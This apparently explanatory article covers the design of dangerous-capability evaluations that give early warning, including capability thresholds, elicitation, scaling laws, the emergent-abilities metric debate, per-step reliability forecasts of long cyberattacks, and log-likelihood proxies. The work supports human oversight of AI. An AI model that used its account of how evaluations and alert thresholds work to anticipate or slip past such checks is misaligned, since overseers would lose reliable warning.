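# Designing dangerous-capability evaluations that give smooth advance warning

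## What an early-warning evaluation has to do

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could enable severe harm, such as breaking into a company's network or helping a novice make a biological weapon. AI developers and government institutes run these tests on new models, usually before release, and many developers have promised stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of ability. Safeguards take time to build, so evaluators also want tests that give warning before a model has a dangerous ability.

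Suppose a test measures how often a model completes an entire cyberattack, with no credit for partial progress. The first three generations of models score 0%, and the fourth scores 60%. Someone following only that score would have no more reason to prepare after the third generation than after the first.

Something close to this happened in 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated attack on a corporate network, "The Last Ones", with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover. It would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 all attempted it and never finished. Then Claude Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, and a later version of the same model finished in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous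 AI cyber capability advancing?* The same runs also yielded a less abrupt number. Opus 4.6 had completed 16 of the 32 steps on average, and the first version of Mythos Preview completed 22. Anyone counting steps could see a model halfway through the attack while the completion score still stood at zero. (Whether 16 steps should have alarmed anyone is a harder question, since the remaining steps might have been the difficult ones.)

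### Harms, thresholds and safeguards

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research nonprofit METR, compares twelve companies' policies and finds that most cover three harms: help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research, which could speed up every other risk. Many policies treat chemical weapons together with biological ones. Some companies also test for autonomous operation, which means a model can copy itself to other servers and earn the money to keep running.

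Nine of the twelve companies set capability thresholds. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer or regulator has said work may continue only with stronger safeguards. OpenAI, for example, requires safeguards before release for models that reach its High threshold, and during development for models that reach its Critical threshold. The wording varies a great deal between companies. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found that Anthropic's February 2026 policy had no cyber threshold, although the company continued to test for cyber ability.

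Thresholds refer to abilities because abilities are easier to test than risk. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society has prepared, so *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls a model's capabilities an "imperfect proxy" for it. The tests are also proxies for the abilities. Nobody can ethically check whether an amateur with an AI model would succeed in building a bioweapon, but an evaluator can instead check whether the model answers questions about synthesising a pathogen. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes four common forms of test: multiple-choice questions, written answers that experts grade, tasks that a model attempts with software tools, and trials that compare people working with and without a model's help.

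Evaluators can't test constantly, and a model may become more capable between tests. Developers therefore set an alert threshold, a lower score meant to warn them that a model is nearing the capability threshold. The distance between the two thresholds is the safety buffer. Some developers state it in months and some in "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The buffer is meant to provide lead time, the time between the warning and the moment a model crosses the capability threshold.

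### Log-likelihood, loss, scaling laws and elicitation

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each of its tokens in turn, and the log-likelihood is the logarithm of that product.

Suppose a correct answer is three tokens long, and a model gives those tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Their product is 0.01, so the model would write exactly this answer about once in a hundred tries. Using natural logarithms, the log-likelihood is −0.693 − 1.609 − 2.303 = −4.605. A better model gives the same tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, which raises the probability of the answer to 0.072 and the log-likelihood to −2.631. If each model tries ten times, the weaker one has a 90% chance of never succeeding.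 The better one still has a 47% chance of never succeeding, though it is seven times as likely to succeed on any one try. Counting successes may well miss this difference, which the log-likelihood measures exactly.

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss is the average log-likelihood per token, with the sign reversed, on a large body of text that the model did not see in training, so lower is better. For the three tokens above, it would be 1.535 for the weaker model and 0.877 for the better one. Some papers report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 1.535 is a perplexity of about 4.6, the same uncertainty as a choice among 4.6 equally likely tokens.

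A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's performance to its size, its data or the computing power behind it. A common form is

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where *L* is the loss, *C* the computing power, *E* the loss that no amount of computing would remove, and *A* and *α* are constants that researchers fit on small models. They then read off the loss of a much larger model before training it. This works well for overall loss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, notes that the same kind of extrapolation breaks down for individual abilities, some of which appear abruptly.

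Elicitation is the effort an evaluator puts into getting a model's best performance, through prompting, tools, further training or more computing time. Better elicitation can make a danger score jump even when the model hasn't changed. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a set of memory bugs in a cybersecurity benchmark. When another team gave the same model better tools and a better working procedure, it exploited 71% of them on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

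### Five requirements for a warning metric

The most basic requirement is that the metric moves well before a model reaches the capability threshold. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, give a formal reason why evaluators should not wait for a demonstration of the dangerous ability itself. They place danger on a single scale and take the result of a set of tests to be the highest level that any test detected. If the model's true level is *y<sub>t</sub>* and the threshold is *y\**, the probability that the tests have revealed the crossing is

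$$1 - \exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right)$$

where *r(u)* is the sensitivity of the tests at danger level *u*. At the moment of crossing, *y<sub>t</sub>* equals *y\** and the probability is zero. It grows only as the model moves past the threshold. With a constant sensitivity of 2 per unit of danger, a model half a unit too far has a 63% chance of having been caught. Better tests shorten the delay but never remove it. The result leans on an assumption that tests never overstate a model's ability, which seems roughly right for tasks a model must actually complete.

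Equal gains in ability should also produce roughly equal gains in the metric's score. Google DeepMind's researchers prefer measures that capture gradual improvement rather than a pass-or-fail result, and METR (2024) asked for a continuous, "evenly-spaced" metric. Without even spacing, a score ten points below the threshold may mean that models will reach it in two years or in two weeks.

An early-warning evaluation's result for the next model has to be predictable from the results of earlier models, so a trend that only looks steady in hindsight is not enough. AISI, for example, tracks the length of cyber tasks, measured in human working time, that models complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. The length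 rose throughout, but its growth rate changed, and forecasters need that rate to predict the next result.

An early-warning evaluation's score also has to track the real danger. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an ability as dangerous when it weakens a real constraint on a credible path to harm, which depends on who is using the model and what they already have. It cites two results that show how much a proxy can differ from the harm. Non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed the multi-step work. An evaluator with only the written-protocol result could easily have raised the alarm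 too soon. It is just as possible to raise it too late if a test covers skills that attackers don't need.

Finally, the warning must leave enough lead time, which depends on both the size of the buffer and the pace of progress. If a developer sets its alert at a quarter of the task length it considers dangerous, the buffer is two doublings. Two doublings would take 16 months at AISI's November 2025 estimate of the doubling time, but a little over 9 months at its estimate from three months later. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company policy that allows more frequent tests or a different alert threshold when progress is too fast for the buffer.

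Testing also uses up part of the lead time. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body, estimates that automated benchmarks take days and that closer examination of a model near a threshold takes up to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first findings are worrying. This can leave very little time. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet its Critical cyber threshold, and said this had made its work on monitoring and containment more urgent. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its main safety policy at the same time.

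### Where the requirements conflict

No known metric does well on all five, and the smoothest metric is often the one least directly related to the harm. Pretraining loss is close to ideal on steadiness and predictability, since developers can predict it before training begins. But it averages over all kinds of text, very little of which concerns intruding on networks or growing pathogens. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) describes how loss declines smoothly while the ability appears abruptly. A developer could therefore predict next year's loss to two decimal places without knowing whether the model will be able to finish a 32-step attack.

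Trials with human participants have the reverse problem. They get about as close to the harm as researchers ethically can, because people attempt a realistic version of the task with and without the model, but they take months to plan, run and analyse. By then the developer may have released another model, and a few trials over several years don't show a trend well.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a bridge between the two: fit a regression that predicts the help people got from older models (*U*) from those models' scores on public benchmarks (*BM*),

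$$U \sim \beta_1 BM_1 + \beta_2 BM_2 + \dots + \beta_n BM_n$$

and then put in a new model's benchmark scores. This would turn quick, cheap tests into an estimate of something close to the harm. The trouble is that each completed trial supplies only a few data points, while the list of plausible benchmarks is long, so the coefficients could be badly wrong. The Frontier Model Forum said in 2025 that nobody could yet reliably predict how gains on specific benchmarks translate into real-world capability. It still thought a sharp break from the historical pattern worth investigating, which is a weaker and more defensible use of the same numbers.

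Keeping results comparable over time can also conflict with eliciting a model's full ability. For its cyber trend, AISI limits every model to 2.5 million tokens per task, though it allows up to 100 million in its simulated network attacks. AISI acknowledges that the limit understates what recent models can do. Without it, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a task length. Even with it, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time. This is saturation, where scores are so close to the maximum that a test no longer distinguishes between models. Tests that detect weak abilities early tend to saturate first, so those that gave the earliest warning may no longer measure progress by the time models approach the threshold.

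### Measuring a model and forecasting one

People often treat two different tasks as one. The first is to measure what an existing model can do. Because the evaluator has the model, they can rerun a test and try better tools if the score looks suspiciously low. A success shows that the model has the ability, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, as the jump from 5% to 71% showed, so measurement gives a lower bound on ability.

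Forecasters can't test the model they are forecasting, because nobody has trained it yet. They have scores from earlier models and an assumption that connects those scores to the next model, and the forecast is only as good as that assumption. Barnett and Thiergart examine the assumption that most safety policies rest on, that easier "precursor" skills appear long enough before the dangerous ability to leave time to act. They describe two ways it can fail. A model may gain the precursor and then the dangerous ability between two tests, so nobody sees the warning. Or the two may arrive together, in which case more frequent testing doesn't help.

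They conclude that evaluations cannot reliably forecast the specific abilities of future models. This is a convincing argument against treating a forecast as a guarantee, but a warning that is right most of the time is still useful to someone who knows how often it is wrong. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* accordingly judges forecasts by their lead time at a capped rate of false alarms. Its successful forecasts for language models concern induction heads, a mechanism for continuing repeated patterns that is far simpler than the abilities needed for a cyberattack.

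The confusion arises partly because one number can serve both purposes. AISI's 6 out of 10 is a measurement. Its doubling time summarises past measurements, and AISI warns that the fitted curve "is not a future prediction, nor a fixed law", but a reader who extends the curve by a year is making a forecast. METR's 2024 protocol made a forecast explicitly. It suggested that a model scoring below one hour on its measure of task length was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe, even after a further fourfold increase in scale. Because the score describes only the model tested, extending that conclusion to a larger successor requires separate evidence on how fast the score rises with scale, which METR said it had not yet established.

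An evaluation result may not hold even for later versions of the same model. The first version of Mythos Preview could not complete AISI's other simulated attack, on industrial control systems, but the later version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. That change on the harder attack is somewhat better evidence of improvement than the rise from 3 to 6 out of 10 on "The Last Ones", which could easily be luck with so few runs. A developer that tested only the first version and assumed the result would hold for the rest of the model's life would have been making a forecast without realizing it.

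## How a scoring rule can turn steady improvement into a sudden jump

Much of the worry that dangerous abilities will appear suddenly comes from a claim about ordinary abilities. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of tasks on which small language models did no better than chance and large ones did much better. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and concluded that nobody could predict such an ability just by extrapolating from the smaller models.

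Arithmetic is one of their clearest examples. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication across several orders of magnitude of training computation. Accuracy then jumped at about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, in a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Accuracy in Google's LaMDA models jumped similarly, but only at 10<sup>23</sup> operations and 68 billion parameters.

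A flat score could also mislead people about why a model was failing. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meanings, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the reason. Google's PaLM later beat chance without the design change they had in mind, once it reached 540 billion parameters. Size also did not reliably predict when an ability would appear. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while older models with 137 billion and 175 billion did not.

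Wei and colleagues warned that risks could emerge in the same way as abilities. They also acknowledged a weakness in their evidence, which is that a test that accepts only an exactly correct answer may make small, compounding gains look like a jump. On six emergent tasks, the log-likelihood of the correct answer improved among small models even while their scores stayed near chance. They considered strict scoring at best an incomplete explanation, because abilities also emerged on many classification tasks. The log-likelihoods also did not let them predict the model size at which scores would rise sharply.

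### A smooth model that produces a jump

In 2023 three Stanford researchers, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned that caveat into a mathematical model. Suppose a model's loss per token on some task falls as a power law in its number of parameters *N*:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{c}{N}\right)^{a}$$

where *c* and *a* are positive constants. Because loss is a negative log-likelihood, the probability of the correct token is

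$$p(N) = e^{-L(N)} = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{c}{N}\right)^{a}\right)$$

which rises smoothly towards 1 as the model grows. Now suppose the test awards a point only if *n* tokens in a row are correct. If an error on one token has no effect on the others, the chance of a point is

$$p(N)^n = \exp\left(-n\left(\frac{c}{N}\right)^{a}\right)$$

For a task of 20 tokens (or 20 steps, since the arithmetic is the same), this gives:

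| Reliability per step | Average steps correct | Chance that all 20 are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 16.0 | about 1% |
| 0.90 | 18.0 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 19.0 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 82% |

Both columns describe the same models. From the first row to the last, the average number of correct steps rises by less than a quarter, while the chance of complete success rises about seventyfold.

The formula doesn't guarantee a sudden jump, though. For success on the 20-token task to go from 2% to 61%, the loss has to fall eightfold. If *a* is 1, that takes a model eight times as large. If *a* is 0.1, it takes one a billion times as large, so the rise is gradual. A sharp jump on a real task therefore requires the loss on that task to fall fast as models grow. ReFORM Reading Group's *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2026), a set of Stanford seminar slides about the paper,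 uses an exponent of 10 in its example of a very abrupt rise. Schaeffer and colleagues use the power law only as an illustration and don't explain why some tasks would have such a steep one.

### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first retested GPT-3's arithmetic. They gave the four GPT-3 models they had access to, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, two tasks: multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers, each after two worked examples. With exact-match scoring and answers of four or five digits, the ability seemed to appear suddenly as the models grew. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts how many tokens must be added, deleted or replaced to get the right answer. This distance shrank gradually as the models grew, as expected under the *p<sup>n</sup>* model, where it is roughly *n*(1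 − *p*).

They also generated more test questions and kept the exact-match rule. All four models now scored above chance, including those that had seemed unable to do the task at all, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer. This is their strongest evidence because only the measurement changed, but it covers just two arithmetic tasks.

Their second test drew on published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. If emergence belonged to the models, it should appear under any reasonable metric. They computed a score for each combination of task, metric and model family, which compares the overall change in performance with the typical change from one model size to the next. At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. In a separate list that Wei had compiled by hand, two metrics accounted for over 92% of the claimed abilities: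 exact string match, and a multiple-choice grade that gives full marks if the correct option gets the highest probability. (That percentage would mean little if BIG-Bench used hardly any other metrics, but it often scores a task in several ways.)

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored some of LaMDA's emergent multiple-choice tasks with the Brier score, which for a two-way outcome is the squared gap between 1 and the probability given to the correct answer. The jumps disappeared. The paper adds that some jumps might be luck, because people could search so many combinations of task, metric and model family. It puts the number of combinations at about a million, but its own figures of 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families give about 88,000.

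The third test in "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" deliberately produced jumps in image models, where the researchers knew of no earlier reports of emergence. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress a picture and then rebuild it, and found that the average error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. When they instead counted only the pictures with an error below a fixed cutoff, the ability to rebuild pictures seemed to appear suddenly. Image classifiers gave the same result when they earned a point only for identifying several handwritten characters in a row correctly. These experiments prove that a metric can create a jump. They are much weaker evidence that metrics caused the jumps reported in language models, and the case for that rests on the paper's other two tests.

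### Too sharp a metric, too few questions, too few models

Schaeffer and colleagues separate three causes of an apparent jump, and each needs a different remedy.

A metric can make steady progress look sudden by multiplying many probabilities together, as exact match does, or by applying a cutoff. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the cutoff case, in which a hidden score rises steadily with scale but the benchmark measures only how often it exceeds a fixed value. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a blog post by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle, whose jump height grows gradually with training while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Similarly, if a model raises its probability for the right answer to a two-option question from 0.45 to 0.55, its multiple-choice grade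 goes from 0 to 1, but its Brier score only improves from 0.30 to 0.20. Evaluators can avoid this distortion by recording the underlying score.

A small success rate can look like zero when a test has too few tasks. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the 20-step task 1.15% of the time. It has a 31% chance of failing every task on a test of 100 such tasks, and a 79% chance on a test of 20. In this case the evaluator can keep the all-or-nothing metric and run more trials, although the number needed grows quickly as the success rate falls.

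With too few models, a gradual rise can fall into the gap between two of them. The largest GPT-3 model in Schaeffer's experiment was 26 times the size of the next largest, so even a fairly gentle curve could look like a step. Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 paper, accepts this in principle but points out in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that developers don't train models at every size. PaLM came in three sizes, each about eight times the last. The gap between models is therefore a problem for someone who wants a warning, even when the underlying curve is smooth.

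Some jumps remain when the metric changes. Wei shows that the loss itself has a large kink on one BIG-Bench task, in which models write out words in the phonetic alphabet. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) still found emergence on two standard multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, with a continuous metric based on probabilities. Schaeffer and other researchers later traced part of the difficulty with multiple-choice tests to the probability that models give to wrong options. Abrupt changes inside a model could also cause jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, not that language models can't have them.

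### When the harm is all-or-nothing too

A more basic objection to switching metrics is that partial success may not matter. Wei gives the example of asking a chatbot for 15 + 23. The user wants 38, and giving 37 partial credit is little help in judging whether the model can add. Harm, too, often depends on completing the task. A ransomware attack that fails before it encrypts anything does little damage, and a pathogen culture that dies at step 19 infects nobody. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* makes the same point about policy, where the metric people care about may be "fundamentally discontinuous". On this view, the jump from 1% to 82% is a real change in the danger, and graphing correct steps only makes it look more gradual.

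This is right about a single attempt but somewhat overstated about danger as a whole. An attacker who loses little by failing will try again. At a success rate of 1.15%, a hundred independent attempts have a 69% chance of producing at least one success, so the danger may be substantial even when the score looks negligible. A skilled person can also finish what a model started, so a partly completed attack can still be useful to them. Neither point applies much when the attacker loses a lot with each failure or has no relevant skill, as with a novice trying to grow a virus.

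The sharp metric describes the harm, and the smooth one helps forecast when the sharp one will rise. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend continuous metrics for this purpose. Wei agrees that a smooth substitute would be very significant if it predicted the metric people care about, but he hadn't seen substantial evidence that any did. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, similarly objected in Quanta Magazine (2024) that the 2023 paper doesn't explain how to predict which metric will jump or when, so in that sense "these abilities are still unpredictable."

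### Forecasting the jump from the steps

The reply works very well in the *p<sup>n</sup>* model itself. Suppose two successive models have losses of 0.4 and 0.2 per token, so their reliabilities are 0.67 and 0.82. They succeed on the 20-token task 0.03% and 1.8% of the time, so a test of 100 questions would probably show no successes for the first and one or two for the second. If the loss keeps halving, the next two models will have losses of 0.1 and 0.05 and will succeed 14% and 37% of the time. A forecaster could predict these rates two generations ahead. If the last model's loss turned out 10% higher or lower than expected, its success rate would still be between 33% and 41%.

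The same model can forecast the length of task that an AI system can manage. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to give the number of steps *H* at which a model's success rate falls to *s*:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

At a reliability of 0.99 per step, a model has an even chance of completing about 69 steps. At 0.995, it has the same chance of completing about 138. An evaluator who tested only single steps would see reliability rise by half a percentage point and might decide that progress had stalled, although the model could now carry out an attack twice as long.

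All this assumes that every step is equally reliable, that errors are independent and that one error ruins the task. Real tasks break each assumption, so the forecast can be wrong in either direction.

First, the steps can be unequal. If a model performs 19 of the 20 steps with a reliability of 0.99 and always fails the other one, its average reliability is 0.94. The formula then predicts a success rate of 29%, but the true rate is zero. When a later model learns the missing step, the success rate rises from zero to 82%, while average reliability rises only from 0.94 to 0.99. The metric hasn't created this jump, and an average over steps gives almost no indication of when it will come. This is why the 16 of 32 steps that Opus 4.6 completed in AISI's simulated attack were hard to interpret. Evaluators need to know which steps a model fails as well as how many.

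Correlated errors usually make the success rate higher than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, where each run is either entirely right or entirely wrong, a reliability of 0.80 per step gives a success rate of 80%, not 1%. The effect is milder when some tasks are easier than others. Suppose a model has a reliability of 0.99 on half the tasks in a test and 0.81 on the rest. The average is 0.90, so the formula predicts 12%, but the true success rate is 42%, almost all of it from the easy half. A forecaster using the average would raise the alarm too late. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites evidence of this pattern in METR's data. When an AI system attempted the same task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

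Errors can also build up as a task goes on. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing lists and adding long numbers, with about 200,000 prompts. The independent-error formula did not fit well. They propose instead that small inaccuracies accumulate inside the model until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. In one simple case of their formula, accuracy on a task of length *ℓ* is

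$$1 - \exp\left(-\frac{1}{r\,\ell^{2}}\right)$$

where *r* measures the noise. If such a model succeeds half the time at length 20, it succeeds 94% of the time at length 10 and 16% at length 40. A *p<sup>n</sup>* curve through the same midpoint gives 71% and 25%. An evaluator who saw 94% at length 10 and squared it would expect 88% at length 20, and would raise the alarm too early. Raju and Netrapalli's formula fitted most of their tasks closely but failed completely on one.

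Zhao tested more directly whether a step is as reliable in a long task as in a short one. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, worked through chains of simple calculations in which each result fed into the next. When the chain had 24 steps, the model got all 24 right in 697 of 800 runs, or 87%. When the same chain continued to step 48, it got the first 24 right in 573 of 800 runs, or 72%. Squaring the short-task result would predict about 76% success on all 48 steps, but the model was already below that at step 24. Most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, dropped by more, 31.5 percentage points, with chains of 48 and 96 steps. The tasks are artificial and the models are small, but the results show that reliability measured on short tasks can overestimate reliability on long ones.

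Sinha and colleagues found that errors in earlier turns can also make models less reliable. They asked models to keep a running total of numbers from a list and inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns. The models, including larger ones, then made more mistakes on later turns. Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show the effect, so a forecaster who fitted a curve to older models without this reasoning would have underestimated the newer ones.

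Correction changes the formula itself. If a model notices and repairs a fraction *q* of its errors before they do damage, the reliability of each step becomes

$$p' = p + (1-p)\,q$$

With *p* at 0.90, success on 20 steps is 12% if the model repairs none of its errors, 36% if it repairs half and 82% if it repairs nine in ten. A test that checked only first attempts at each step would give 0.90 in all three cases, so it could miss the rise.

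More accurate models aren't necessarily better at correcting their own errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI systems for long tasks, reports a comparison in which GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its errors while a far more accurate model corrected 16.7%. These figures come from a 2025 study of reasoning problems and shouldn't be applied to present-day cyberattacks. In the formula, though, even a 26.8% correction rate would raise success from 12% to 22%. The survey adds that recovery from errors depends increasingly on the software around a model, so a developer could raise the success rate without training a new model.

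*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes the well-known pessimistic argument that a 1% error rate per token leaves a 100-token answer correct only 37% of the time. It argues that models can correct their own errors and that errors concentrate in a few key tokens. Concentration alone doesn't help much. If five key tokens each have a 20% error rate and the other 95 have none, the average error rate is still 1%, and the answer is correct only 33% of the time. Concentration helps long answers only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the length, as the paper proposes.

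*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applied the simple model to METR's tasks in software, cybersecurity and research, using human working time in place of steps. Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, and the data fitted reasonably well. In February 2026, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* instead accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which success falls more slowly on long tasks. For a task ten times as long as one that a system completes half the time, the original model gives a success rate of 0.1%, while the revised curve, with the typical value that Hamilton found, gives about 6%. This difference, a factor of about sixty, matters to evaluators because they look in this range for early signs that a system could carry out a long attack.

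Zhao shows that we can't infer from the revised curve why success falls more slowly. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, produces the same shape as a failure rate that declines within every task. The curve may still summarize METR's tasks well, but a forecaster can't safely apply it to a particular cyberattack without knowing which explanation is true.

Evaluators can check the link between the smooth and sharp metrics on easier versions of the dangerous task, where models already succeed sometimes, and record individual steps. To record the steps, somebody has to know what they are. Barak doubts that people always will, especially before anyone has solved the task, so he thinks a precise forecast of a model's loss may not reveal which new tasks it can do. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) likewise says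 a smooth measure makes an ability predictable only if researchers can identify it beforehand. AISI could count 32 steps because it had designed the attack. If a model found a different route into the network, with steps nobody had listed, the count could stay low until the attack succeeded.

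## Using the probability of the correct answer as a proxy

Counting steps only works when someone knows the steps in advance. Many tests require knowing only the right answer. An evaluator can then score a model by the log-likelihood it assigns to that answer, even if the model would never produce it.

The evaluator feeds the model the question followed by the reference answer and reads off the probabilities the model gave to the answer's tokens. The model doesn't generate any text, so the result doesn't vary by chance and a single pass is enough. If the probability of the correct answer rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the log-likelihood rises from −13.8 to −9.2. Scoring sampled answers to 100 questions would almost certainly miss this improvement.

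Longer answers get lower log-likelihoods simply because they contain more tokens, so evaluators usually divide by length. Models also split text into tokens differently, which makes a score per token hard to compare between model families. Bits per byte avoids this problem:

$$\text{BPB} = \frac{-\log_2 p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question})}{\text{length of the answer in bytes}}$$

A 40-byte answer with a probability of one in a million scores 0.50 bits per byte, and lower is better. The evaluator needs access to the model's token probabilities, which an outside tester may not have.

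### How wrong answers spoil the forecast

Even with a smooth score for the correct answer, researchers found accuracy on multiple-choice tests hard to predict. A year after the 2023 argument about metrics, its lead author looked into the reason with a different group. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed single questions through the calculation that turns a log-likelihood into a mark. It starts with the negative log-likelihood $\mathcal{L}$ of the correct choice, which gives its probability among all the texts the model could write:

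$$p_{\text{all}}(\text{correct}) = e^{-\mathcal{L}}$$

The next step drops every text except the listed choices and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1:

$$p_{\text{listed}}(\text{correct}) = \frac{p_{\text{all}}(\text{correct})}{\sum_i p_{\text{all}}(\text{choice}_i)}$$

Accuracy on the question is 1 if the correct choice has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. The Brier score uses the same rescaled probabilities:

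$$\text{Brier} = \sum_i \left(y_i - p_{\text{listed}}(\text{choice}_i)\right)^2$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for the correct choice and 0 for the others. Lower is better.

Schaeffer's group ran five families of open models (Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360, none larger than 13 billion parameters) on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks in subjects such as science, mathematics and reading. Many of the models were checkpoints, copies saved partway through training. For each question, they correlated each score with the computation used to train the model. A forecaster wants these correlations close to 1, because then models trained with more computation reliably score better on that question.

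On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when scored by log-likelihood. Converting log-likelihoods to probabilities changed nothing, because the correlations used only the models' rank order, which the conversion preserves. Rescaling the probabilities to cover only the listed answer choices cut the share to about 40%. The share was roughly the same with the Brier score and lower with accuracy. This ordering of the metrics held at least 82% of the time across benchmarks, model families and summary statistics, whichever kind of correlation the group used.

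The rescaling does the damage because it brings in the wrong answers. Here is a made-up question with four options, answered by three successive models:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct choice | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Probability of wrong choice A | 0.0008 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Probability of wrong choice B | 0.0006 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Probability of wrong choice C | 0.0006 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
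| Log-likelihood of the correct choice | −6.91 | −5.52 | −4.14 |
| Correct choice's share among the four | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Brier score | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The probability of the correct choice quadruples with each model, so its log-likelihood rises in even steps. But Model 2 gets the question wrong because the probability of wrong choice A has grown even faster, as may happen if the training text often repeats a common misconception. Accuracy therefore makes Model 2 look misleadingly worse than Model 1. The Brier score does the same, even though it is continuous, because it is calculated after the rescaling has mixed in the wrong answers. So the 2023 advice to prefer continuous metrics is too broad for forecasting, where the metric should also leave out the wrong options.

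Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these ups and downs don't cancel out over many questions, because accuracy depends on whether some wrong option overtakes the right one, and a shift of probability between two wrong options can change that in ways that don't balance. A forecaster would therefore have to predict the probability of each wrong option on each question. This may be possible, since the probabilities of right and wrong choices tended to rise together. However, for any given probability of the right choice, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

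The group measured correlations across existing models. They did not hold out the largest models and try to predict their scores, so the 90% figure suggests that log-likelihood is a good quantity to extrapolate, but it doesn't measure how accurate those forecasts would be.

### Forecasting in two steps

Two-step forecasting extrapolates the smooth quantity and converts it to accuracy only at the end. A forecaster first fits a line from computing power *C* to the negative log-likelihood of the correct answers, then an S-shaped curve from that to accuracy. In symbols, the pair might look like this:

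$$\mathcal{L}(C) = a - b\log C, \qquad \text{Acc}(\mathcal{L}) = g + \frac{h-g}{1+e^{k(\mathcal{L}-m)}}$$

where *g* is the score from guessing, *h* the highest score possible, *m* the midpoint of the climb and *k* its steepness.

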